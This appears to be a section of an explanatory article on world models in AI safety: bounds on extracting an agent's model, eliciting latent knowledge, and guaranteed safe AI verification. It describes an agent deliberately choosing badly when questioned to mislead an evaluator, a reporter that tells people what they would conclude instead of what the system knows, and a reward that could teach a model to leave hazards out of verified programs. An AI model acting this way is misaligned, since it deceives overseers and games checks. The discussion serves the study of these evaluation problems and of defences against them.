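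### When the agent can't observe everything

The original theorem also requires the agent to observe the full state and to act without randomness. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both requirements, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would contain no information. With $n$ attempts at the transition, the new bound is

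$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac1n, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $n = 100$, this is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.11 for one with $\delta = 0.4$.

The result seems to imply that an agent whose observations are all identical must still know its environment. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After the first action, the agent can do no better than move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make all the attempts. It only needs to know which outcome is more likely. The result might not hold under a time limit.

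If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing the underlying world. For example, the robot on a ring of either five or ten cells could achieve every goal about which readings come next without knowing the ring's size. Since it never needed to learn the size, no set of questions about its choices could recover it.

### If the system behaves differently when questioned

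The theorem applies to the choices an agent makes in response to the evaluator's goals. Competent choices reveal an accurate model even if the agent behaves differently at other times. The evaluator then knows what the agent can predict, but not what it will do with that ability. Richens and colleagues likewise caution that the theorem shows a model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

An agent that deliberately chooses badly when questioned breaks the assumption of competence, so the bound no longer holds. For instance, it might pretend the ramp works only 30% of the time. The evaluator needs only the first action to make an estimate, so if the test ends there, the agent can mislead the evaluator without losing anything.

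Making the agent finish some of the goals changes that. At $k = 5$, pretending that the probability is 0.3 means choosing A, which succeeds 15% of the time, over B, which succeeds 85% of the time. Over 20 such goals, the agent would succeed about 3 times and an honest one about 17 times. The evaluator should choose at random which goals the agent has to finish, without announcing them in advance. Poor results would still not show whether the agent was pretending or really didn't know, and small lies would take many more trials to detect.

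Richens and colleagues also describe a version that recovers the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. It assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its model. For the vehicle that misses 5% of hazards, this version would recover a model without those hazards. Extraction can therefore help when an agent misreports its model, but it can't correct an error that appears in both the model and the report.

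### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the camera cannot tell. They ask how to train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions, to state what the system knows.

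The difficulty is that a reporter can get the same score by translating what the system has inferred or by predicting what a person looking at the camera would conclude.

| What happened | Camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that predicts the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Open theft | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Theft hidden by a picture | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

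People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. If the third case enters the training data, people will be fooled and label it incorrectly. If that happens once in 1,000 examples, the honest reporter scores 99.9% and the other scores 100%, so training favours the wrong reporter.

The honest reporter may be simpler, in which case ordinary training would tend to find it. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could fail for an advanced system, since translating its complicated internal model might be harder than predicting a person. A solution could be useful without working in the worst case, but it would have to work where people can't check the answers, and success on questions they can check is weak evidence of that. A system may also not represent anything that corresponds to "the diamond". Restricting the questions to simple physical facts reduces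 this problem but doesn't remove it.

Reading the answer from the network's internal activity doesn't avoid the issue, because somebody still has to interpret that activity. For instance, the tools Anthropic used to translate Mythos 5's activity into words can produce made-up details.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem points to a solution, since it guarantees that a sufficiently capable agent's choices contain an accurate model. This approach avoids training a reporter on human labels, but the evaluator has to give the agent goals about the diamond itself. If people rewarded the agent during training whenever the camera showed a diamond, it may treat "keep the diamond in the vault" as "keep a diamond on the camera". The evaluator would then recover an accurate model of what the camera shows. The ambiguity is now in the agent's goals instead of its answers. Cifuentes's result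 similarly depends on whether goals refer to states or observations.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more demanding use of world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier might produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

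Such a guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Suppose the verifier correctly proves that a vehicle hits at most 1% of the hazards in its model. If the model leaves out 5% of real hazards and the vehicle hits all of them, the true failure rate can be as high as 5.95%.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates danger. In the Cruise collision, a cautious model would have treated the pedestrian as possibly anywhere the sensors hadn't ruled out, including under the car, and a verifier would have rejected any movement. However, the car would also stay stopped after many harmless bumps and block the road.

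The framework also allows several world models at once. Suppose a model with a weight of 90% gives a 1% chance of harm, and another with a weight of 10% gives a 20% chance. The weighted average is 2.9%, but an upper bound that has to hold in both models can be no lower than 20%. Neither figure accounts for a hazard that is missing from both models.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model doesn't have to be complete, in response to the objection that nobody can model the open world accurately enough. The detail it needs depends on the specification and where the system will operate, so their approach is much more plausible for a fenced-off warehouse than for a general assistant on the internet. Richens and colleagues also worry that agents will become capable faster than people can model their environments, and propose extracting the model from the agent. But then the model again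 comes from the system being tested, and the theorem covers least well the rare events that matter most for safety.

Another objection is that environments change after verification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents verify their world models continuously as they learn. In the paper's example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although forklifts use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the robot has rarely been there. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a program and correct it using counterexamples from the verifier. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

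Delgrange describes the verifier as "no longer an external auditor but a co-evolving module". Such a verifier could respond quickly to changes, but it would depend on the limited data the agent had collected. He also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. A program that leaves out the forklifts could pass more easily than one that includes them, so the reward might teach the model to omit hazards. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to score each program against shortcut recordings that the agent had neither collected nor seen.
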